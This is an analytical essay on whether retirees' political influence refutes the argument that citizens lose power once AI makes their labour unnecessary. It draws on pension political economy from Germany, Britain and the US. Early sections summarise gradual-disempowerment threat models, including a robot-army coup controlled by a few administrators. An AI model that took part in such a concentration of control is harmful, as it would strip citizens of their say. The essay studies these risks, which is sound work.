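# Retirees' political power as evidence that non-working citizens can keep influence

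## The leverage argument and why retirees seem to contradict it

Retirees have left paid work and live on pensions and savings. In rich democracies they are a large and growing share of the population. They supply little labour and no soldiers, and their public pensions are among the biggest items in government budgets. Yet governments hesitate to cut their benefits. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government announced that it would stop the winter fuel payment, a yearly sum towards heating bills, for all but the poorest pensioners. Within a year it had promised to restore the payment to most pensioners. The CSPA, an association of retired British civil servants, calls the result disastrous for Labour and warns politicians to take account of pensioners' power when designing policy. In the United States, the historian Samuel Moyn has written a book against the power of the old. The host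 of *Old-igarchy* (2026), a podcast interview from The Ringer, says Moyn's thesis is that elderly Americans are hoarding wealth and power.

Many writers on artificial intelligence make the leverage argument, which holds that citizens have political influence because the state depends on their work, taxes and military service, and that they would lose this influence if the dependence ended. If the argument is right, a group that has stopped working should have little influence, but retirees seem to have a great deal.

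### From dependence to influence

The best-known statement of the argument is a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues. Gradual disempowerment means the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. According to the paper, people steer a state explicitly by voting. They also steer it implicitly, without anyone having to intend it, because the state needs workers whose wages it can tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders. If a government treats these people badly enough, they contribute less.

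Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made the historical case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He thinks voting matters less than most people suppose, since citizens already have weak control over their governments. In his view, governments treat citizens well mainly because they need them.

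AI would then remove the government's need for its citizens' labor. A government could tax AI companies instead of wages and use machines as clerks and troops. Duvenaud illustrates the loss of leverage with a coup. Today the plotters have to persuade many soldiers, and a doubtful citizen can call a soldier to ask who is in charge. With a robot army, the plotters would need only the few people with administrator access.

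It is harder to show how this would weaken the vote, and Duvenaud offers two explanations. The first is competition between countries. States that let people take a real part in decisions would fall behind states that leave decisions to faster machines, so every party in office would face the same pressure. Voters would keep electing candidates who promise human oversight, and those candidates would keep failing to deliver it. The second is idleness. People who live on a state income can only get richer by persuading the state to give their group more, so many would become something like full-time activists. In Wiblin's highlights of the interview, Duvenaud says that a state can tolerate civil disobedience while most people have jobs to go to, but would collapse if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had time for it. Governments would therefore restrict the freedoms that make voting effective.

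In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti describes the same dependence as a veto. However rich or well armed the powerful are, they live off other people's work, and those people can withdraw it.

In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave the argument an economic form, which they called the intelligence curse. They argue that states and large companies care about ordinary people because people generate taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power through votes or threats to the regime. Schools, roads and fair courts pay for themselves when the people who use them earn more and pay more tax. Once the revenue comes from AI, that return disappears, and so does the reason to invest. Drago and Laine compare this situation to that of rentier states, which live on oil or minerals. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while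 oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a shift from the OECD pattern towards the rentier one as a sign that the curse had begun.

The rentier comparison is weaker evidence than it first looks. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, repeats it and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Oman. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per head. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when it was still 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Their explanation is that rulers who fear revolt buy their people off. So a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them, but it may not give them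 any political power. Duvenaud describes the well-connected Saudis who hold make-work jobs as having very little political room to manoeuvre. Retirees in democracies are a harder case for the leverage argument because they have political influence as well as financial support.

Some writers assume that people would keep their political influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and his co-authors would object that this assumes the point in dispute. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant says that specialists each assume some part of society they know less well will solve the problem. Economists, for instance, leave it to politics. But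 appealing to the vote is an evasion only if the vote's power depends on work. The leverage argument asserts this more than it proves it, and retirees are the obvious case to check it against.

### The counterexample

A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion raised this challenge, asking for a good story about why disempowerment "hasn't already happened to humans". The commenter wrote that social systems do not care about people who are not taxpayers, contributors, customers or part of the selectorate (the people with a say in who rules), and asked why modern economies then support so many non-participants, including many who are clearly a drain on resources.

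The comment does not mention retirees, but they are better evidence for its argument than any other group. A state that pays for children's schooling gets taxpayers later, while spending on an eighty-year-old brings no such return. Retirees also cannot strike. A government could cut pensions without touching any worker's freedoms, since the pension office has records of who receives what, and it would save money at once. If states looked after people only for the return on them, retirees should be among the first to lose out. They also have the free time that Duvenaud expects to turn citizens into intolerable activists, yet democracies have not restricted their rights for that reason.

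Retirees are not quite the people the commenter had in mind. They have mostly stopped working, but they still vote, shop, own homes and pay tax on what they spend. Their political power can therefore count as evidence against the claim that influence requires work, but it is little evidence about whether people who also lack a vote and property could keep influence.

One forum reply drew on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book on how rulers stay in power, which argues that citizens get as much freedom and benefit as suits their rulers in the short term. Rulers who need skilled labour therefore build schools, while those with gold near their ports don't need to. The same commenter pointed to Belarus, where mass protest after Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election had no effect on the government. This argument explains schools well enough but not pensions, unless rulers need pensioners for something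 other than work, most obviously their votes in a democracy. Another reply restated the premise that people have less bargaining power when they are relied on less, which is the claim in dispute.

A third commenter came closer to an explanation, arguing that participants are at least partly aligned with non-participants because people care about their loved ones even when those loved ones are a drain on resources. The commenter also conceded that history has many cases of societies killing or sterilising unproductive people, often when resources were not scarce. This care is therefore real but unreliable, and it comes from people who still have something to withhold.

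Few writers on AI use retirees as a counterexample. The economist Robin Hanson, who has compared humanity after automation to retirees, comes closest. In his interview, Duvenaud uses old people as an example of weakness. He notes that people already defend property taxes by saying the taxes push old people out of houses larger than they need and make room for younger families, and he expects machines to put similar pressure on humans.

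### Whose work has to matter

How far retirees undermine the leverage argument depends on what it claims, which its defenders do not always make clear. On an individual reading, each person's influence depends on their own work, so it should fall when they retire and fall furthest among those who retired longest ago. Retirees clearly contradict this. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, even built a model in which leaving work increases people's influence, because workers divide their political effort between their occupation and their age group, while retirees can put all of theirs into pensions.

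On a collective reading, the leverage argument requires the state to need its citizens as a whole, but not every one of them. Retirees do not test this claim, because every rich democracy with powerful pensioners also has a large labour force that the state could not do without. Testing it would require a country where hardly anyone's work mattered, and none exists. This would be the case under full automation, a hypothetical condition in which AI and robots do nearly all paid, administrative and military work.

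Most of the authors seem to hold the collective reading. Duvenaud says he would not be very scared of a machine government if humans were still indispensable in some important roles, a condition that requires only some humans to be indispensable. Borretti attributes the veto to a society. Drago and Laine are less consistent. Their example of Silicon Valley firms that lavish meals and laundry on programmers concerns the value of particular workers, so it gives no reason to expect that a retired programmer would be treated well.

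So retirees refute a version of the argument that few people defend. But defenders of the collective reading still have to explain how protection extends from the people the state needs to the people it doesn't. This is easy to explain for some goods, since a state can hardly run honest courts for workers and crooked ones for their parents. Pensions are different, because the state pays them to a separate group and could stop. The main question about AI is whether whatever makes governments keep paying pensions would still do so if there were no longer any workers.

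Most public pensions depend unusually directly on workers. In a pay-as-you-go system, the contributions of people working now pay the pensions of people retired now, with no savings behind the promise. The budget balances when the average pension, as a share of the average wage, equals the contribution rate multiplied by the number of workers per retiree. With a rate of 20 per cent and three workers to each retiree, the system can pay a pension worth 60 per cent of the average wage. With two workers to each retiree, it can pay only 40 per cent, or the rate must rise to 30 per cent to keep paying 60 per cent. Britain's new state pension was worth £230.25 a week, by the CSPA's figures, to someone with 35 years of National Insurance contributions. Those 35 years establish the claim, but the money comes from people at work today. Without wages the system would have no income, even if retirees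 had made all their contributions, and the state would have to find the money elsewhere, most likely in taxes on capital.

### Where retirees' power might come from

Of the explanations for retirees' influence, voting and lobbying depend least on workers. A University of Bath blog reports an Ipsos estimate that Britons aged 65 and over were almost twice as likely as those under 25 to have voted in the July 2024 general election, and the author argues that this gives politicians a clear incentive to favour the old. The economists Hans-Werner Sinn and Silke Uebelmesser forecast when older voters would hold the majority on pensions in Germany.

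Past contributions are a second possible explanation. People who have paid in for decades believe they have earned their pensions, and others tend to agree. If this belief protects retirees, it would also protect people who had worked before automation, but not a generation that never had the chance to work. Family ties, the explanation from the forum, would cover more people, since children who have never held a job have parents too. But these ties protect people only to the extent that their relatives have influence of their own.

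Workers may also defend pensions because they expect to grow old and hope to draw one, but this link is weaker than it seems. In *Reconsidering Seniority Bias*, Anderson and Lynch (2007) dispute the common assumption that pensioners and workers near retirement share an interest in keeping the pension system as it is. They find that how unions organise their members strongly influences what those members want.

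*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people without wages could still live on capital, and that if AIs earned wages, humans could tax them at more than half. It expects only a small fraction of humans to own the capital, so it predicts that power will become concentrated, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict that everyone will lose power. This kind of security is already uneven among retirees. Most retired people in Britain have a private pension on top of the state one, but by the CSPA's count, 1.36 million have no pension savings and rely on pension credit, a means-tested benefit.

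## Votes and lobbies: the case that retirees have power of their own

If retirees' influence comes from voting, a country's age structure should show roughly when they will start to get their way. In *Pensions and the path to gerontocracy in Germany*, Sinn and Uebelmesser (2002) tried to estimate the year in which German voters would stop supporting cuts to the pay-as-you-go pension, assuming that everyone votes for their own financial interest. After that year, they wrote, Germany would be a gerontocracy, a democracy in which older voters form the majority that decides pension policy.

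### A pension cut put to the vote

Sinn and Uebelmesser consider a small hypothetical reform. From 2001 on, the government sets the contribution rate one percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been and cuts pensions to match. Workers can put what they save into a private pension. Sinn and Uebelmesser leave this private pension out of their calculations because savings that earn the market rate don't change anyone's wealth in present-value terms.

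For each age group, Sinn and Uebelmesser add up the change in income from the year of the vote until expected death, discounted to the present. A 25-year-old gains, because forty years of lower contributions outweigh a distant loss of pension, while a 70-year-old only loses. A voter at the indifference age, somewhere between the two, neither gains nor loses. They compare this age with that of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by age. The reform can pass only while the median voter is younger than the indifference age, because most voters then gain.

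The cut to existing pensions is essential. Sinn had earlier proposed a transition that honoured every pension claim people had already earned, but voters would have no reason to support it, because workers would pay for today's pensions while saving for their own, pensioners would gain nothing, and the people who would benefit are not yet born.

On these assumptions, 51.4 per cent of eligible voters would gain from the reform in 2012. That majority would disappear around 2015 (2016 in the article's abstract), and by 2018, 53.0 per cent would lose. Sinn and Uebelmesser thought that the old would then be restrained only by fear that the young might emigrate and by altruism towards their own descendants.

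The date is sensitive to the model's assumptions. *When Will the Germans Get Trapped in Their Pension System?* (2001), the working paper that preceded the article, puts the turning point in 2023. The article uses a newer official population projection and puts it seven or eight years earlier. With majorities as thin as 51 or 53 per cent, modest changes in the assumptions can move the date a long way. Both versions also assume that people of all ages are equally likely to vote. Older people in fact vote more, so they should reach a majority of the votes cast sooner than the model implies.

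A simplified example shows where the indifference age comes from. Suppose there are 1.5 contributors for each pensioner, and everyone works until 65 and then draws a pension for 20 years. Each percentage point on the contribution rate funds 1.5 per cent of the average wage in pension for each retiree. Cutting the rate by a point therefore costs a retiree 1.5 per cent of a year's wage each year, or 30 per cent over 20 years. A worker saves 1 per cent of a year's wage for each year left until 65. Saving 30 per cent takes 30 years, so the indifference age is 35.

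This leaves out interest. If interest rates run two points above wage growth, early savings are worth more and the indifference age rises to about 45. The 20 years of savings and the later loss of pension are then each worth about 16.5 per cent of a year's wage today. With a gap of four points, the indifference age is about 50.

Sinn and Übelmesser put the median German voter's age at 47 in 2001 and projected that it would be 50 in 2012 and 54 in 2030. If the indifference age, above which voters lose from the reform, is 35 or 45, the reform would already have failed in 2001. If it is 50, the reform would have passed in 2001, tied around 2012 and failed after that, which is close to the published forecast. The indifference age depends on the assumed interest rate, so whether the old already have a majority depends heavily on that assumption.

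Ageing raises both the median voter's age and the indifference age, at which a voter neither gains nor loses from a cut in pension contributions. With only one contributor per pensioner, a one-point cut in the contribution rate costs a retiree 20 per cent of a year's wage instead of 30, and the indifference age rises from 45 to about 51 (with interest two points above wage growth). Workers get less back for what they pay in, so more of the middle-aged want to pay in less. The old gain a majority only because the median voter's age rises faster than the indifference age. In the article, the indifference age rises by three years between 2000 and 2030, while in the working paper the median voter's age rises by seven.

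In the model, the majority that defeats the reform consists of retirees and workers in their fifties and early sixties. BMAS's *Umsetzung der Empfehlungen der Alterssicherungskommission* (2026), a fact paper from the German labour ministry, puts people aged 65 and over at just over 23 per cent of the population, so they could outvote everyone else only if most younger adults did not vote. The model supports the claim that votes protect pensions, but many of those votes come from workers the state still needs.

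### Time and a single issue

To win as a minority, retirees need some advantage besides numbers. Casey Mulligan and Xavier Sala-i-Martin think that not working is itself the advantage. *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* (2003) extends their 1999 model to young and old people in two occupations, say doctors and lawyers. Before each election, every group campaigns to persuade the rest of society to care about how much its members have to work. A young lawyer divides his effort between the causes of his age group and his occupation, while a retired lawyer campaigns only for the old. Candidates then offer the taxes and transfers that will win the most votes. The old end up with money from the young, along with tax rules that encourage them to retire, which leaves them with even fewer other concerns.

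The theory explains why many public pension systems penalised wages but not investment income. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin found that 55 of the 73 countries with data for 1995 had pension rules that pushed old people out of work, usually by withholding the pension from anyone who had a job. Elderly Spaniards and Belgians lost the whole pension if they earned any wage. Yet in 89 per cent of countries, investment income made little or no difference to the pension. A programme meant only to relieve poverty would be unlikely to deny a pension to a retired cleaner with a part-time job while paying one to a retired millionaire.

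They also interpret the growth of American spending on the elderly as a rise in political power. Federal programmes for the elderly grew sevenfold, from 1.3 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 9.1 per cent in 1996, while the share of Americans aged 65 and over grew from 8.1 to 12.8 per cent. But starting in 1950 makes the rise look larger, since Social Security, the American public pension, was still small and Medicare, the health programme for the elderly, did not exist. In the 1890s, pensions for Union Army veterans took 1.2 per cent of national income and went to 1.5 per cent of the population. Relative to national income, that was slightly more per head than the elderly received a century later, though the veterans had a different kind of claim because they had fought for the state.

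The theory has more trouble with unemployed people. They also have free time and an obvious shared interest, yet few would call them politically powerful. In the 1999 version, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin allowed that the old may also differ from other groups because nearly everyone expects to become old, while few people expect to change their race or even their occupation. If this is what sets retirees apart from the unemployed, retirees' advantage comes partly from workers who expect to grow old themselves.

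The main American lobby for the elderly, AARP, which had 34.8 million members around 2001, fits the theory better. *Fortune* magazine asked 329 Washington insiders, including members of Congress and senior White House officials, to rank lobbies by their clout, and AARP came first in three consecutive annual rankings. The lobbying methods the insiders rated highest were having active allies in a congressman's district and getting members to telephone and write letters. Three of the four they rated lowest involved spending money, such as on television advertisements and hired lobbyists. These ratings favour groups whose members have time. The elderly had also concentrated their effort in two of the 87 lobbies on the 2001 list, while 48 lobbies each represented some group of workers.

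In the fourth ranking, AARP lost first place to the National Rifle Association. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin report that *Fortune* blamed AARP's decision to admit anyone over 50. Retired members tended to want Social Security left alone, while working members were more willing to accept changes that would keep it going until they retired. The theory would predict this loss of focus. However, the rankings measure only AARP's reputation, and a lobby that politicians fear may not have won much from them.

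In work from 2003 that Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin discuss, the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues that Social Security itself helped make older Americans politically active. People who depend on a government cheque have a reason to follow what politicians do with it. They vote and write letters to protect it, politicians leave it alone or enlarge it, and the next group of retirees has more to defend. Campbell writes that their power to get what they want is "in part a legacy of existing public policy".

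If Campbell is right that pensions partly created the retirees' lobby, then lobbying cannot fully explain the pensions, and something else must have started the programme. Her account suggests that a group without jobs can keep a benefit it already has, but it gives much less reason to think that such a group could win one in the first place.

### Larger budgets, smaller pensions

If old voters dominated politics, pensions should become more generous as electorates age. Tepe and Vanhuysse (2009), in *Are Aging OECD Welfare States on the Path to Gerontocracy?*, tested this in 18 rich democracies between 1980 and 2002. From 1990 the median voter's age was rising three times as fast as in the previous thirty years, so any effect should have begun to show. Total spending on pensions did rise with ageing, but individual pensions stayed the same or shrank, which they describe as "cutting smaller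 slices out of larger cakes". For example, if the number of pensioners grows by half and the government cuts each pension by a fifth, total spending still grows by a fifth.

A large pension budget is therefore poor evidence of retirees' power, since it may only mean that there are many retirees. Shrinking pensions don't prove weakness either, because governments might have cut them much more if retirees didn't vote. The data also end before the years when Sinn and Uebelmesser expected the old to take control in Germany.

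Tim Vlandas, a political economist at Oxford, thinks the old have since become powerful enough to slow whole economies. He calls their influence through voting and lobbying "grey power". In *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023), he argues that people who live on pensions and savings have little to fear from a recession but much to fear from inflation. He and Abel Bojar studied 65 elections in more than 25 countries and found that pensioners were less likely to vote for the government when inflation was high, but did not punish it for unemployment. Vlandas argues that politicians who depend on these voters protect pensions and spend less on schools and childcare, which lowers growth. He accepts that individual pensions may not have become more generous, but argues that the growing total leaves less money for everything else. In *Aging advanced capitalist democracies* (2026), he tests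 the argument on 21 democracies from the 1960s onward and again finds that ageing shifts budgets towards pensions and lowers growth.

In *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, Alexander-Shaw replies to his 2023 article and doubts that older voters want anything so uniform. More British pensioners want the government to increase spending on education (four in ten) than on pensions (three in ten). Sixty per cent of people over 65 call the economy an important problem. Low inflation also suited businesses and investors, so old voters need not be the reason governments pursued it. But Alexander-Shaw accepts that the old can vote for their interests when a single issue is at stake. Her example is the 2017 election, in which Theresa May's Conservatives lost their majority partly over a proposal to tax property wealth to fund social care.

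They disagree mostly about economic policy in general, and much less about whether retirees can defend a particular benefit. Alexander-Shaw's survey figures count against the idea that pensioners vote only in their own financial interest, but a pensioner who doesn't ask for a bigger pension may still vote against anyone who cuts it. This defensive kind of grey power would also fit the frozen pensions that Tepe and Vanhuysse found.

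### Germany after the turning point

By the article's dates, Germany has been a gerontocracy for about ten years. Its pension law at first changed as Sinn and Uebelmesser expected. About two decades ago, when the young were still projected to be the majority, the government decided to raise the retirement age gradually from 65 to 67. But in the mid-2010s it let people with 45 years of contributions retire at 63 on a full pension, according to AP's *Germany's leader pledges to reform a creaking pension system* (2026). A 2025 package extended a guaranteed minimum pension level relative to wages and improved pension credits for mothers.

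However, the burden on workers did not grow as forecast. According to BMAS, the contribution rate fell from 19.9 per cent in 2007 to 18.6 per cent in 2018 and has stayed there, because more women took jobs and more workers immigrated. So far the old have not had to choose between lower pensions and higher contributions from the young.

That choice is now close. Without reform, the ministry expects contributions to rise above 21 per cent by 2050 and the pension level to fall. In June 2026 an official commission made 33 proposals, chiefly to put part of people's pension insurance into market investments, as Sweden does. Sinn and Uebelmesser had thought this kind of move towards funding would be impossible after about 2015. The commission also proposed raising the retirement age with life expectancy from 2031, by roughly six months a decade, and ending full pensions at 63. Chancellor Friedrich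 Merz promised to carry out the proposals in full.

The government has since retreated on some of this. The November draft writes the funded pension into law but leaves most of its rules for later. It keeps early retirement on a full pension after 45 years of work, though the age limit will now rise. *Rentenentwurf verfehlt Einsparziele der Kommission* (2026), a news item based on reporting by *Die Zeit*, says the draft falls well short of the commission's targets for stabilising contributions. On 1 December the coalition agreed to scale back the early retirement option gradually, according to The Straits Times' *German coalition agrees to scale back early retirement option, sources say* (2026). A week later it postponed the cabinet's decision on the package until 2027, against the chancellor's clear wish, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Rentenpaket wird verschoben* (2026) reports.

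Most of the cost would fall on people who are still working. A later retirement age would not affect people who have already retired, nor would the larger deductions for early retirement that the draft introduces from July 2028. Current pensioners would lose something too, because pensions will again rise more slowly than wages from 2032, and the reform would slightly widen that gap. But they would lose far less than under the reform that Sinn and Uebelmesser modelled, which cut pensions already in payment.

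The forecast therefore has mixed support. A German government still believes it can propose a funded pension ten years after self-interested voters should have ruled one out, though it has not yet passed the law. It has also been careful with people who already draw a pension. Their votes may be the reason, but a government with no fear of old voters might do the same, because it is easier, and arguably fairer, to ask a 45-year-old to work six months longer than to take money from an 80-year-old who cannot go back to work.

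### Winter fuel and the triple lock

Britain's Labour government cut winter fuel payments to people already retired, and within a year it had to give most of the money back. Vlandas, in *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe*, counts the cut among "comparatively minor reforms" that nonetheless proved untenable. Labour gave way even though it had less reason than the Conservatives to worry about pensioners. Nearly 70 per cent of people over 70 voted Conservative in the 2019 election, and Labour campaigned in 2024 on a platform aimed more at the young.

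This is good evidence that cutting a benefit for retirees is politically dangerous, but weaker evidence that retirees alone make it dangerous. Younger people may also have disliked the cut, on behalf of their parents or because it seemed mean, and we can't tell from the reversal alone who forced it. Some pensioners also didn't get the payment back.

The triple lock, a much more expensive promise, has survived. Since 2010 it has raised the state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. Over time this pushes the pension up faster than either prices or wages. Suppose prices rise by 5 per cent and wages by 2 per cent in one year, then prices by 1 per cent and wages by 5 per cent in the next. After two years prices are up about 6 per cent and wages about 7 per cent, but the pension is up more than 10 per cent. Vlandas writes that neither Labour nor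 the Conservatives have so far risked scrapping the rule, which he attributes to the weight of older voters in the electorate.

Fear of those voters probably explains much of the parties' caution, even if only three in ten pensioners are asking for more. But younger people also have an interest in the rule. If the triple lock lasted, today's young workers would gain more from it than today's retirees, because someone who is 30 now would have more than three decades of these increases built into their pension before they drew it.

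## Contributions, family and expected old age: the case that retirees depend on workers

Retirees are a minority of voters, so public pensions can last only if many workers support or at least tolerate them. A small lobby can often win a benefit that costs everyone else very little, but pensions are too expensive for that. *A Positive Theory of Social Security* (Tabellini 1990) cites an estimate from the 1980s that more than half of American workers paid more in social insurance contributions than in income tax. Workers may accept these contributions because they think retirees have earned their pensions. They may also want pensions for their parents, or for themselves later on.

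### Contributions as a claim

In 1941 Luther Gulick, who was running a study for the US Treasury, told President Franklin Roosevelt that funding Social Security with a payroll tax had been a mistake. Roosevelt conceded the economic argument but said the tax was there for political reasons. The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re: Famous FDR Quote* reproduces Gulick's note of the conversation. According to the note, Roosevelt wanted contributors to have a legal, moral and political right to their pensions. With the tax in place, he said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

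The idea is that people who see money deducted from their wages for decades will regard the pension as repayment and a politician who cuts it as a cheat. A pension paid out of general taxes would look more like poor relief. Gulick's note is good evidence of what Roosevelt intended, but it doesn't show whether the plan worked.

The legal right, at least, proved weak. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against Ephram Nestor, according to the case summary on Oyez. The government had deported Nestor for his 1930s membership in the Communist Party. A 1954 law stopped the pensions of people deported on such grounds, and he argued that it took away property he had already earned. Justice John Harlan wrote for the majority that a pension depends on a worker's record of earnings and not, in any true sense, on the taxes the worker has paid. He contrasted it with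 an annuity, which people buy under a contract. Congress had also reserved the right to change or repeal any part of the Social Security Act. The Constitution still protected pensioners from arbitrary laws, but only those "utterly lacking in rational justification".

Nestor lost his pension despite his record of work. He had no vote, since he wasn't a citizen, and by then he was living abroad. His case proves little about retirees in general, but the ruling means that American retirees cannot rely on the courts to stop Congress from cutting their pensions. Their contributions protect them only if voters and politicians think they should.

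Many people do seem to think, up to a point, that workers who paid in more should get larger pensions. Breyer, Breunig and colleagues (2025), in *Between Beveridge and Bismarck*, surveyed 3,989 Germans about two imaginary pensioners who had each worked for 40 years. One had always earned and paid in twice as much as the other, so under German rules he would get €2,000 a month and the other €1,000. Of the respondents who first read an explanation of this rule, 49 per cent called it at least rather fair. Only 24 per cent would have kept the exact split, and 72 per cent wanted more for the lower earner. On average, they still gave the higher earner more, at about €1,715 to €1,285.

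So most Germans in the survey wanted contributions to count, but not to be the only factor. Both men in the example had worked full careers, so we can't tell from the answers what people would give someone who had never paid in. The pension system may also have partly created this belief, as Roosevelt hoped. Breyer and colleagues cite earlier research that found people in countries with earnings-related pensions are more willing to accept that higher earners should get more. But those countries may have chosen such pensions because people there already thought this way.

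### Voting for a parent's pension

Tabellini's explanation, published in final form in 2000, relies on family ties. In his model, workers and their retired parents vote on the payroll tax in every period. Workers pay in proportion to their wages, while every retiree gets the same pension. Parents and children care about each other, but not enough to give each other money. Nobody can bind future voters, so workers cannot secure their own pensions by voting for their parents' pensions now, and they consider only whether the gain to a parent is worth the tax.

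Suppose there are two workers for each retiree, the average wage is £30,000 and the tax is 10 per cent. Each retiree then gets £6,000. Suppose also that workers value a pound given to a parent as much as 30p of their own, so they would never give a parent money voluntarily. A parent's £6,000 pension is worth £1,800 to them. Someone who earns £12,000 pays only £1,200 in tax and votes for the pension, while someone on the average wage pays £3,000 and votes against it. Workers who earn less than £18,000 vote for it, and those who earn more vote against. Retirees are a third of the voters, so if they all vote for the pension, they need just over a quarter of the workers to join them for a majority.

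The average worker in this example cares about a parent as much as the poor worker does, but still votes against the pension. Workers' concern for their parents leads to a pension only because richer workers pay more than their share of the cost.

Tabellini tested the model by comparing countries' spending on social security and welfare around 1980. As he expected, countries with more old people and more unequal incomes spent more. But the result for inequality was statistically significant in only some versions of the test, and the model did poorly when he compared only industrialised countries. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2002), in *Social Security and Democracy*, later found practically no link between inequality and pension spending in 65 countries. Even a firm link would not show that people were voting for their parents, because poor workers might support a redistributive pension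 for their own benefit.

Tabellini also admits that the model leaves out the option of paying a flat sum to every young person too. If the government could do this, poor workers would prefer it, and every worker would vote against sending money to the old. He suspects that history explains why the poor have so often sided with retirees instead. Conde-Ruiz and Galasso (2005), in *Positive arithmetic of the welfare state*, argue that pensions have wider support than other welfare programmes partly because retirees are the most homogeneous group of voters. On this account, retirees' votes matter a great deal, but retirees still need low-paid workers to make up a majority.

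Care for family can also restrain retirees, as Sinn and Uebelmesser hoped it would in Germany. In *Antisocial Security*, Grafstein builds on Tabellini's model to show that voters who care about their descendants may protect their own benefits but accept cuts later. The German reforms roughly follow this pattern, sparing current pensioners most of the cost.

Workers may also vote for their parents' pensions out of self-interest, to avoid having to support their parents themselves. In *Children and the Elderly*, the demographer Samuel Preston (1984) lists this as a source of political support for the old, and he expected it to grow as people lived longer and had fewer children. He estimated that the average American couple aged 40 in 1980 had 2.59 living parents and 2.72 children. If the birth and death rates of 1980 continued, a couple of that age would eventually have 2.88 living parents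 and 1.78 children.

### Paying in for one's own old age

Workers who expect to retire have a reason to want a pension system, and that reason grows stronger with age. This is why workers in their fifties side with retirees in Sinn and Uebelmesser's model. The economist Edgar Browning had already described such a majority in a 1975 model, which Mulligan and colleagues summarise, where the old and the middle-aged together outvote the young.

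This theory works only if the result of the vote is permanent. If each generation votes afresh, today's workers could stop paying today's retirees and still hope that the next generation would pay them. Tabellini thinks this assumption is a serious flaw, since no electorate can bind its successors and governments have repeatedly changed pension laws. Sinn and Uebelmesser similarly assume in their forecast that a change in the contribution rate is permanent.

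Other economists, whose work Tabellini cites, have suggested that reputation could take the place of a binding promise. Each generation pays its parents' pensions as long as its parents paid for their own parents. If a generation refuses, the next one refuses to pay for it. Suppose workers pay £100,000 over their careers and expect £120,000 back, both in today's values. Ending the scheme would save them £100,000 but cost them £120,000, so they keep paying. If they expected only £80,000 back, they would do better to end it. They also have to believe that another generation of workers will follow and keep paying, because workers who knew they were the last contributors would have no selfish reason to pay.

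Opinion polls give some support to the idea that people defend pensions because they expect to be old. In a 1982 Gallup poll that Preston reports, support for raising contributions to rescue Social Security was only 7 percentage points higher among old people than among others. School funding divided the generations much more. When Gallup asked in 1983 about paying higher taxes for local schools, 45 per cent of people under 50 were in favour and 46 per cent against, while those aged 50 and over were opposed by 62 per cent to 28. This difference fits the idea, since all adults can expect to need a pension but none will be schoolchildren again. Family ties could produce the same pattern, though, because people under 50 are more likely to have both children at school and parents on a pension.

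### Retirees who own property

Some of retirees' influence may come from their houses, shares and private pensions. In *Children and the Elderly*, Gibson-Davis and Percheski (2018) found that the wealth advantage of elderly American households over households with children grew substantially between 1989 and 2013.

Retirees who own property are a weaker counterexample to the leverage argument. A retired shareholder supplies capital to companies, pays tax on the income and can move the money elsewhere. A state might court such people for much the same reason that it courts workers. Preston also lists wealth, size and the ability to organise among the things that make an interest group powerful.

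However, many retirees own very little. Preston cites an estimate that 56 per cent of elderly Americans would have been poor in 1978 without government transfers such as Social Security. If retirees were protected by their own property, these people should have fared worst, but poverty among the old fell, mainly because Social Security expanded. Richer retirees may have helped poorer ones, since they also draw on the programme and defend it. But poor retirees still depended on whoever was willing to pay for it.

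### Children and the elderly

These explanations all predict that governments will look after retirees. Cases that lack some of the sources of support can help us tell them apart. Preston compared the elderly with children, who also depend on other people's work but cannot vote.

In 1970, 16 per cent of American children under 14 lived in poverty, compared with 24 per cent of people over 65, according to figures from Preston quoted by the Albert Shanker Institute (1985). By 1982 the rate for the elderly had fallen to 14.6 per cent, while the rate for children had risen to about 23 per cent. In 1983 the federal government spent about $7,700 on each elderly person, and 9 per cent as much per child through its main programmes for children.

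The federal figures exaggerate the difference, because states and local governments pay for most schooling. Preston found that total public spending per elderly person was about three times that per child in both 1960 and 1979. This stable ratio is some evidence against the view that votes explain the gap. In the congressional elections of 1966, people over 65 were less likely to vote than those between 35 and 64. By 1982, those aged 65 to 74 had the highest turnout of any age group. If turnout determined spending, the ratio should probably have begun to rise before 1979.

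The evidence that retirees' votes influenced spending is better after 1979. Governments cut programmes for children, and the number of children on the main cash benefit for poor families fell from 72 to 52 for every 100 children in poverty. Spending on Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes for the old and the poor, rose by 63 per cent in three years, while the children's share of Medicaid fell. Congress also defeated the large cuts to Social Security that President Reagan proposed in 1981 and 1982, which fits the defensive kind of grey power.

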